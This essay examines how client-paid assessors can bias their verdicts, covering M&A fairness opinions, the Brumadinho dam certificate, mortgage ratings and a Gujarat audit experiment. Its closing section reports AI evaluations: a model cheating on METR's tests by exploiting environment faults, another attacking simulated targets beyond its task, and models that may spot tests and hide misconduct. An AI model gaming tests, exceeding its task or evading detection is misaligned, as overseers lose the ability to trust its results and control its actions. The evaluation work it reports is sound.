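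The seller's bank earned an average of $4.2 million, or about 1 percent of the deal's value. Only about 16 percent of the average fee was fixed. The premium averaged 58.9 percent in the 65 deals where the whole fee depended on completion, and 50.5 percent in the 53 deals with the largest fixed share. Critics would predict the reverse, though the difference was not statistically significant. It shrank to about three points when adjusted for the fact that a high price automatically increases the contingent part of a percentage fee.

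Calomiris and Hitscherich also found no sign that banks sold their clients cheaply to please a buyer they had worked for before. The premium averaged 53.4 percent when the seller's bank had previously worked for the buyer and 54.9 percent when it had not.

These results count against the simplest version of the critique, but the comparison has important gaps. Even in the group with the largest fixed share, an average of 58 percent of the fee was contingent on completion, so most of these banks still had a good deal to gain from it. The sample contains only completed deals, so it leaves out any bad deal that a bank stopped. It also excludes management buyouts and other going-private deals, where the conflict is likely to be worst because managers or insiders may be on the buying side.

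A second group of studies examined the valuations. Cain and Denis (2013), in *Information Production by Investment Banks*, used the valuations that banks disclosed in fairness opinions for negotiated mergers. The sample was more than 500, according to Notre Dame's announcement of the research, *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012). On average, the buyers' banks overvalued the companies, and by significantly more than the sellers' banks did. Top-tier banks were more accurate than others, but accuracy was unrelated to whether the bank's fee was contingent.

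The direction of the error fits the critics' account, because a high valuation makes the price look like a bargain for the buyer. The lack of a link with fees fits less well. Fees may have little effect on bankers' judgment, or banks may favor their clients to win later business, which matters to a bank under any fee arrangement. Bebchuk and Kahan's argument allows for the second possibility, which a study comparing fee contracts would have trouble detecting.

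Cain's earlier dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, contains stronger evidence that the letters carry information. It studies mergers from 1998 to 2005 and finds that sellers' banks valued their clients correctly on average. That alone would not prove much if the valuations were compared with the agreed price, because a banker who worked backward from the price would also come close to it. But the dissertation also finds that the buyer's shares did better around the date the opinion became public when the seller's bank had valued the company further above the price. Investors seem to have learned from the valuation that the buyer had got a good deal.

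This usefulness is slightly awkward for the seller's shareholders, because the market learned from an opinion calling the price fair that their company might be worth more than they were about to receive.

### Do deals with a letter turn out better?

The simplest comparison reflects poorly on fairness opinions. Anil Makhija and Rajesh Narayanan studied 1,927 deals from 1980 to 2004. Narayanan told the trade publication The Middle Market, in *Regarding fairness opinions, pros ask what's fair*, that the average premium was 48 percent when banks had provided an opinion and 54 percent when they had not. He described the work as unfinished at that point.

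A gap like that could arise even if fairness opinions did no harm. A board is more likely to want an opinion when it expects trouble, for instance because the price is low, so deals with opinions may start out worse. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for this in deals from 1996 to 2011 and found that fairness opinions did not reduce shareholders' wealth.

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied sellers and buyers separately and found different results. For sellers, having an opinion did not affect the deal's outcome. This is roughly what one would expect if sellers bought opinions for legal protection. It does not prove that the bankers would have approved anything, since a careful banker who confirmed an already fair price would not change the outcome either.

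The results for buyers, only 37 percent of whom obtained an opinion, were more mixed. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and those with opinions from several advisers paid even less. This suggests that a skeptical valuation can help a buyer negotiate. Yet buyers with an opinion had returns around the announcement that were 2.3 percent lower than those of buyers without one, and the gap was wider when the premium was high. Perhaps boards were more likely to request an opinion when they already had doubts about the acquisition, and investors shared those doubts. Investors may also have taken the opinion as a sign that the directors wanted protection.

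If that is right, a fairness opinion can help lower the price in one deal and help a buyer defend an expensive purchase in another. An average across all buyers would combine the two effects.

### What happens to valuations when lawsuits become more likely

The most direct way to test the protective motive is to see what bankers do when legal risk changes. In *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*, Yost (2024) describes such a study, which he conducted with Claudia Imperatore, Gabriel Pundrich and Rodrigo Verdi. They collected the valuations in sellers' fairness opinions for mergers completed between 2000 and 2015.

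In 2007, two changes in Delaware law made appraisal more attractive to investors. In an appraisal, shareholders who oppose a merger ask a judge to value their shares and receive that amount instead of the merger price. A court ruling in May made seeking appraisal less risky, and an amendment to the statute in August required interest for the period before judgment. By 2013–2015, nearly one in three Delaware companies sold in a merger faced an appraisal claim. Other shareholder lawsuits over mergers also became more common there.

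A seller's bank can make such a lawsuit less promising by valuing the company lower, so that the agreed price appears near the top of the range. The researchers therefore compared Delaware companies with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after 2007. They used two measures:

- **The choice of comparable companies.** They worked out the typical valuation ratio for every group of companies that the bank could have picked from the same industry, and then ranked the group that it actually picked.
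- **The discounted cash flow valuation.** They divided the average of the bank's values by the merger price.

The first measure fell by 16.2 percent of its average for Delaware companies relative to companies elsewhere, and the second fell by 5.2 percent. If a bank had previously valued a company at its $1.2 billion price, the second change would lower that valuation by about $60 million. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2008.

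The drop was larger in management buyouts and going-private deals. It was also larger when the seller's chief executive took part in the negotiations and the board had no independent committee. Shareholders in these deals have the most reason to distrust the process, and therefore to sue.

Other changes around 2007, including the start of the financial crisis, could have affected Delaware companies differently, but the legal explanation is convincing because the pattern later reversed. Rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 sharply reduced merger lawsuits in Delaware. When the researchers extended their data through 2018, they found that valuations there had risen back to roughly their pre-2008 level.

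The lower valuations appear to have limited appraisal petitions. After 2007, petitions rose by 11.4 percent among Delaware sellers whose banks had chosen highly valued comparisons, and by 7.0 percent among those whose banks had chosen lower-valued ones. Premiums rose by about 3.1 percent for Delaware sellers overall but fell slightly for the group with lower-valued comparisons. Protection against appraisal may therefore have reduced the price shareholders received. Causation could also run the other way, because a bank that has to defend a low price needs lower-valued comparisons.

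The direction of these findings is more certain than their size. Imperatore, Pundrich and colleagues (2021) summarized an earlier version of the study in *The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations*. That version used 663 opinions, tested only the choice of comparable companies, and reported a fall of 32.8 percent, about twice the later figure.

Another study seems at first to contradict this one. Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions*, found that banks strategically choose large, fast-growing companies with high valuations as comparisons, and that these traits are associated with higher premiums. A seller's bank would choose such companies if it wanted to argue for a higher price. J.P. Morgan did something similar for Twitter when it applied ratios well above the median of its comparison group.

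The two findings can both be true. Eaton and colleagues describe which companies banks tend to choose as comparisons, while Yost and his co-authors measure how that choice shifted in one state as lawsuits became more likely. A bank could start with flattering comparisons to help it bargain, then choose less flattering ones as the threat of a lawsuit grew. It would be choosing comparisons to serve a purpose in both cases, first to bargain and then to reduce its legal risk.

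*Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (2019), a summary of a dissertation, covers discounted cash flow valuations of public companies sold between 2006 and 2016. The valuations contained relevant information that the companies' share prices before the deals did not reflect, but they also showed signs that the banks had partly worked backward from the agreed price. The best short summary of the evidence as a whole is probably that the valuations are informative but biased toward the result the client needs.

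These studies show that legal risk affects both the demand for fairness opinions and their content, but none can establish how often an opinion is procedural cover. A court that gives an opinion weight because it contains a valuation should know that the prospect of a lawsuit may have helped shape that valuation.

### The refusals that nobody counts

Defenders say that the public sees only favorable letters because the unfavorable ones never get written. A banker who has trouble reaching a favorable conclusion normally warns the board before it votes, and the company then renegotiates the deal or drops it. The New York City bar association told regulators in 2005 that this happens much more often than people realize. "The reason you don't see unfairness opinions is that those deals won't get done," a leading merger lawyer told the *Wall Street Journal* that year (quoted in Calomiris and Hitscherich).

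Neither the lawyer nor the bar association gave a number, and nobody appears to have published a count of refused or unfavorable opinions in the United States. Such a count would be hard to compile because a company that abandons a deal before signing usually has no reason to file a proxy statement about it, so the banker's doubts stay private. Both accounts also come from lawyers, whose profession depends on the deals. The practice they describe is plausible, but outsiders can't check how common it is, which partly determines how much a favorable letter should reassure them.

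Renegotiation does not always show that the fairness review worked. Southern Peru's committee responded to Goldman's low early figures by changing the method of comparison. A count of preliminary objections would still treat that case as an example of a banker doing its job.

Unfavorable opinions are rarely seen, but experts in Australia publish reports that sometimes find an offer "neither fair nor reasonable". *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* examined 2,888 transactions between 1991 and 2013. Other things being equal, an unfavorable report led the buyer to increase its premium by 5 percent, though by less if the seller was in a weak bargaining position. A favorable report made the deal more likely to succeed, but an unfavorable one did not change the odds. Buyers therefore seem to have paid more instead of walking away.

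This is good evidence that an outside opinion can help shareholders when the expert is free to object and the shareholders can read the objection. US banks may achieve something similar by raising doubts in private. But a private warning gives shareholders no leverage of their own, and it helps them only if the board is willing to use it.

### What FINRA Rule 5150 requires

US regulators have dealt with the conflicts mainly through disclosure. In November 2004, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, asked for comments on a possible rule. According to Calomiris and Hitscherich, CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, replied that contingent fees gave banks a very large incentive to approve deals whatever the circumstances. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, questioned how any board could rely on a bank that would earn most of its fee only if the deal closed.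 Lawyers and the securities industry answered that boards usually prefer contingent fees because they align the bank's interests with the shareholders'.

The regulator submitted its proposal in June 2005, and the SEC (2007) approved an amended version that October. Posner explains in *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions* that FINRA was concerned that shareholders were not learning enough about the banks' conflicts. The rule is now FINRA Rule 5150.

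Under FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, the disclosure duties apply if the bank knows, or has reason to know, that the company will provide or describe the opinion to its public shareholders. The bank's letter must then cover:

- whether the bank advised any party to the deal, and whether its pay for the opinion or the advice depends on the deal closing
- any other significant payment that depends on the deal closing, such as a fee for lending to the buyer
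- paid relationships with the parties during the past two years, or ones that both sides expect in future, if they are material
- which of the client's important information, if any, the bank verified independently
- whether a fairness committee inside the bank approved the opinion
- whether the opinion addresses what insiders will receive from the deal compared with the public shareholders

Banks must also have written procedures for approving their opinions. Bebchuk and Kahan had doubted that such procedures would help much. An internal committee can stop a careless or overly loyal banker, but it works for the same bank and has the same interest in pleasing clients.

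The rule leaves in place most of the practices critics object to. A bank may still accept a contingent fee, and it must disclose that the fee is contingent but not its size. It may rely on management's forecasts without checking them. FINRA does not define fairness or prescribe a valuation method. It also does not require a bank to publish its range of fair prices or show how the result would change under other assumptions. While the proposal was pending, Davidoff wrote that he thought regulators were missing the central problem. He wanted a standard-setting body to write guidelines for the valuations themselves, and expected this to do more than disclosure to address conflicts of interest.

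The rule also lets a bank keep quiet about its hope that satisfied managers will hire it again, which Bebchuk and Kahan saw as the strongest pressure on the bank. The bank must disclose a future relationship only if both sides already expect it.

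## What happens when a company picks and pays the assessor of its own safety?

An assessor who depends on the company it assesses has a reason to report good news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. False reports fell by about 80 percent after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors and began re-checking the auditors' work.

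Bankers who write fairness opinions also depend on the client for their fees. A poor fairness opinion mostly costs shareholders money, whereas a poor safety assessment can kill people who never dealt with the company or its assessor.

### The certificate for the Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding tailings, the waste left from processing ore, collapsed at an iron ore mine that the Brazilian company Vale ran near the town of Brumadinho. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable. The mud buried the canteen, where workers were eating lunch, and the warning sirens did not go off. The disaster killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

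Vale needed that declaration to keep the dam in operation. Mining companies in Brazil must send the national mining agency a declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year and must stop work at any dam without one, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Unlike a fairness opinion, the declaration was compulsory, so Vale had more to lose from a refusal than a board selling a company would have.

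TÜV SÜD's engineers had been studying the dam's main weakness, liquefaction, for months. Tailings can suddenly start to flow like a liquid, and this dam had no separate wall to hold the waste back. BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that TÜV SÜD had €4 million in contracts with Vale at and around the site, including one from December 2017 to assess the liquefaction problem and suggest solutions. In March 2018 the subsidiary reported trouble with the dam's drainage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that follows claims against companies. In May one of TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil wrote to another that "everything points that it won't pass." One of the attempted solutions failed in June. In November, after TÜV SÜD had issued the declaration, staff were still writing to each other that the dam had a liquefaction problem.

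Engineers judge stability by a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength the dam has / strength it needs to stay standing.

A safety factor of 1.3 means that the dam has 30 percent more strength than it needs. The Brumadinho dam's factor was too low to pass. TÜV SÜD then lowered the required minimum below the measured figure, according to an analysis on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. An inquiry committee, CIAEA, found that the scientific article TÜV SÜD cited in support was not intended to set minimum factors. The BBC reported that the engineers also attached conditions to the certificate, such as no explosions around the site, which was unrealistic in a mining area.

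TÜV SÜD was also advising Vale on how to fix the dam it was certifying. CIAEA criticized TÜV SÜD for accepting a much larger consultancy contract from Vale around the time of the audit, since an assessor with that much other work from a client has more to lose by refusing to sign.

### What pressure did Vale apply?

Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, told police that Vale had pressured him to sign. Prosecutors alleged that Vale's executives had told him to declare the dam stable or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Vale responded in a court filing that Namba's accusations implicated only himself, Reuters reported in *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam*.

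Two other firms had refused to certify the dam and had lost the work, according to the BBC. Prosecutors described a method of "retaliation and reward" in which Vale shut out auditors that objected and gave contracts to those that went along (Agência Brasil, 2020).

US regulators made similar allegations, because Vale's shares also trade in New York. The SEC (2022) charged the company with manipulating safety audits, obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and misleading investors. Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). Records collected by NYU Law show that Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle, so no US court tested the allegations at trial.

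If the account of the two refusals is right, some assessors were willing to turn Vale down. Their refusals did not close the dam, because Vale could hire someone else to issue the public certificate, a practice known as opinion shopping. An honest refusal protects the public only if the company cannot replace the assessor, or if the regulator learns of the refusal and acts on it.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says the dam was stable when it issued its declarations and that its engineers followed Brazilian law and technical standards, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*. It also points out that an inspection by the authorities in November 2018 found no safety problems. In a statement about the collapse, the company said the declaration described the dam's condition at the time the document was sent to Vale. Goldman's letter to Twitter's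 board had a similar limit.

TÜV SÜD's later letter to Vale makes this defense harder to accept. In March 2019 it wrote that its experts could not confirm the stability of nine dams, and that the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters." This suggests that the generous assumptions were not confined to one dam, though it does not prove that the nine dams were unsafe.

### Where the court cases stand

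The main civil case against TÜV SÜD is in Munich, where the company has its headquarters. The claimants, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims along with the municipalities of Brumadinho and Mário Campos, want more than €600 million. The court is applying Brazilian law and spent three days in May 2026 hearing an expert on it. On December 2, 2026, it began a round of three hearings with TÜV SÜD's engineers to establish what risks they had identified and what they based the declaration on. iG expects further hearings in the first half of 2027 and a decision that year.

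The claimants say that a refusal to certify would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and warnings to residents. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively shown a causal link between its certificate and the collapse. Vale's record complicates the claimants' argument, because the company had already replaced two assessors and might have replaced a third. But the law would have required Vale to stop work at the dam until it found a replacement.

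Criminal hearings in Brazil opened in February 2026. The charges include intentional homicide, according to taz's *Dammbruch im brasilianischen Brumadinho*, and the court has set aside 76 days for testimony. Agência Brasil (2026) says the hearings will run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. There are 15 to 17 individual defendants, depending on the source, including former Vale managers and engineers and TÜV SÜD staff. In April 2026 a higher court revived the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's former chief executive, according to Agência Brasil (2026). A lower court had dismissed it two years earlier for lack of evidence that he was involved.

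German prosecutors are investigating too. They said in May 2026 that they expected to finish by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Before the collapse, the certificate kept the dam in legal operation, as Vale needed. It did not save Vale from paying for the damage. Under a settlement signed in 2021, Vale owes 37.5 billion reais, about €6.1 billion, in compensation.

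### When the law requires a good rating

Before 2008, rules gave paid opinions a similar power in the bond market. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription before the crash of 1929, according to the 2011 US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. They later switched to an "issuer-pays" model, in which the company or bank selling the bond pays for its rating.

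Much of the agencies' growth in the 2000s came from mortgage bonds. A bank would buy thousands of home loans and sell investors the rights to the repayments. It divided these rights into layers, called tranches. The lower tranches absorbed losses first, so the top ones could earn a AAA rating, the highest grade. Banks also pooled tranches from many such bonds and divided the pool into new tranches, creating collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Investors could not easily examine all the underlying loans, so they relied heavily on the ratings.

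Between 2002 and 2007, the combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion to more than $6 billion. Most of the increase came from complex products like these, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The investigators found that analysts at Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, knew that mortgage risks were rising. But stricter ratings could have slowed the market and cut the agencies' profits. In an August 2006 email quoted by Insurance Journal (2011), an S&P employee compared the agencies' dependence on issuers to "a kind of Stockholm syndrome."

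Ratings shopping can inflate a rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond's true expected loss is 4 percent, and each agency's estimate has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the issuer always picks the lowest estimate, the estimate it picks will average about 3.15 percent with three agencies to choose from and about 2.84 percent with five.

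Later downgrades fit this explanation. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and fell further, than tranches with several ratings. An issuer that has received one generous rating has little reason to publish a second, stricter one. The pattern is only suggestive, because tranches with a single rating may have differed in other ways.

Regulation made the problem worse. Some banks, insurers, pension funds and other institutions had to hold assets with AAA or investment-grade ratings, so an issuer needed a good rating to reach some of the largest buyers. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that these requirements pressured the agencies to inflate their ratings. A buyer that needed AAA bonds to satisfy a regulator also had less reason to complain if the rating standard was lenient. A statute barred the SEC, the agencies' main regulator, from supervising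 the substance and methods of their rating models.

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007. They began mass downgrades in July 2007, and by the end of 2008 more than 11,000 downgrades had affected securities with AAA ratings. The Senate investigators say the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage bonds and CDOs to junk, the range for speculative debt.

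The agencies blame an unprecedented fall in house prices, which surprised almost everyone, and say they had warned about risky loans. This is a reasonable objection to using the downgrades alone as proof of bias. Even an honest underestimate of the chance of a national housing crash would have made thousands of ratings fail together, because the bonds all depended on the same market.

Comparisons between ratings made under different incentives are better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite two in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers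 and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A surprise fall in house prices would not easily explain either result.

After the crisis, the US Congress considered radical changes to the issuer-pays model but passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform law without them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Brumadinho and the mortgage ratings are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often such assessments fail. Duflo and colleagues measured how an ordinary audit market performed, then changed it for half the factories.

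Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and water, and reports to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

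But the factory still chose and paid the auditor, and the low price suggested that some auditors were not doing the work. Most factories in the study were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the existing one. The reform had four parts:

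- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

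A one-in-five chance of a re-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding re-checks on them all.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories that had kept the old system. The next table compares the auditors' reports with these independent readings. "Dust" means suspended particulate matter, and "just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

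| Measure | Factory chose and paid | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the dust standard, but 59 percent of the independent readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which is hard to explain if they were honest. An auditor who invents a reading has a reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low.

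Factories could have caused some of the gap by running their filters on audit days, since they knew those dates in advance but the re-checks were unannounced. Factories under the reformed system also knew their audit dates, yet their auditors filed far fewer false reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

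### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, had a standard deviation of about 203 milligrams per liter at factories whose wastewater received no further treatment. If it fell by the same fraction of a standard deviation as the average water pollutant, it dropped by about 61 milligrams per liter, or about twice the legal limit of 30.

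Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. When the researchers capped a few extreme readings, the overall fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The regulator's behavior probably explains why the cleanup was so concentrated. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly above the limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases. An accurate report therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and other factories a much weaker one. Better auditing would probably have achieved little if the regulator had ignored the reports.

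Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the factories' cleanup costs.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every factory under the reformed system received random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It therefore does not show that ending client payment would have been enough. It also does not show that client payment alone caused the false reports, since the old system lacked regular re-checks and its fees were too low to pay for proper sampling.

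The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to judge because the bonus began a year later. When the bonus started, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported at the other factories. The researchers did not randomize the bonus separately, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depended on the others. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept making up readings. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid less than their costs, they could not have paid for the sampling.

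The results may also be weaker elsewhere or over a longer period. The experiment lasted two years, and auditors might eventually have colluded with the people who re-checked them. Still, the experiment provides much stronger evidence about incentives than any single disaster, because factories were randomly assigned to the reform.

### When client-paid assessments work

The experiment also suggests that auditors can become more accurate while the client still chooses and pays them. After engineers re-checked one of an auditor's factories late in the second year, that auditor's reports on factories under the old system became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues, who call the evidence tentative, think the auditors realized someone might check their work there too.

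In related work on the same market, the researchers also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Presumably some factories wanted an audit that the regulator would believe.

A simple calculation shows when these pressures should be enough. Let F be what the assessor gains by giving a false approval, L what it loses if someone exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. Honesty pays if

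q × L > F.

Suppose F was the full €4 million of TÜV SÜD's contracts around the Brumadinho site, and L was the €600 million the claimants now want. Honesty would have been more profitable if the chance of exposure was above about 0.7 percent. But the contracts could have led to more work, and the court may award less or nothing. The engineers and managers who decide whether to sign may also care more about losing a client this year than about a lawsuit against the parent company several years later.

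A concentrated market does not guarantee accurate assessments, although a large assessor with few rivals should have more future business to lose and so more reason to do good work. By some accounts, the three largest credit rating agencies issued about 98 percent of all ratings, yet concern for their reputations did not keep their mortgage ratings accurate. Regulations required many investors to keep using ratings, so the agencies probably had fewer customers to lose than other discredited assessors would.

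Re-checks are the more dependable of the two, but they only work on something a second assessor can measure. Another engineer can sample the same wastewater a few days later, and another evaluator can rerun a test of an AI model's hacking skills. It is much harder to re-check a judgment that a price is fair or that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because two competent assessors can honestly disagree.

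## Who assesses frontier AI models, and on what terms?

Frontier developers mostly choose their own outside assessors, as Gujarat's factories did, and decide what the assessors may see. Payment arrangements often differ from Gujarat's, since many of the best-known assessors are nonprofits and some take no money from the companies they examine. They still depend on those companies for access, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

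Only a few organizations assess frontier AI models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much models can do without human help and reviews how developers manage the risks. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or work against their developers. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Commercial testers include Irregular, a security firm that examines models' hacking skills.

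### What developers usually allow

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, described three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own tests by repeating them or checking their design, examine the same safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. For example, if a company reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an outsider might rerun the tests behind that result. To do that properly, the outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get.

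The Forum says that developers involve assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It adds that few outside organizations can do this work rigorously and securely. Assessors have no common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare.

Brundage and colleagues described the same practice less favorably in January 2026. They wrote that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer shares private information, it is usually under a one-off contract that the public rarely sees. The developer can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Readers may not learn the exact test conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

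Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit assessor, and all three would probably get more work and better access if developers followed the paper's advice. Even so, in both accounts the developer largely sets the terms. They differ on whether this is a sensible way to get useful results or a serious weakness.

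Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that are useful for comparing those terms. At level 1, an assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the assessor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

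The wider view matters because a model can do harm without ever reaching the public. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the nonprofit says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- Some of the most serious risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally.
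- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.
- A model may recognize that it is taking a test and behave differently.

Apollo Research has done much of its work for system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Its *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

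Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so neither needs a developer's fee, but both get early access through agreements with the companies. Few of the detailed terms are public. Commercial testers' contracts are also mostly private, so it is hard to know what a firm like Irregular earns from a developer or whether it may publish a finding its client dislikes.

The UK institute has published at least one set of results that reflected badly on a developer. On September 28, 2026, it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task without being asked. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's anti-hacking filters, so the figures reflect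 the model's tendencies more than what an ordinary customer would encounter. OpenAI had started releasing Astra on September 3. It may have seen the results before then, but there is no public sign that they changed the release.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI sent a setup guide for the testing software and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier pilot. METR used the models remotely and worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, which METR (2026) discloses at the top.

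METR wanted to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

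| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

The second figure is about 24 times the first. Scoring cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, while scoring it as success can credit the model with work it never did. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the last row is so wide, with an upper end of about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. METR wrote that none of the numbers was a "robust measurement" of what Sol could do.

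Even without the cheating, METR would have had trouble measuring a very capable model, because only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

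METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on its broader judgment because the main test had not produced a usable figure. They were the part of the report that mattered most for the release, and they were favorable to OpenAI.

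METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating through its own monitoring and sharing its findings. It also found some reassurance in how obvious the cheating was, arguing that the company would probably notice something worse. But it warned that if later models showed far fewer signs of bad behavior, they might have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it makes a future clean result hard to interpret, because either an honest model or one that hides its misconduct could produce it.

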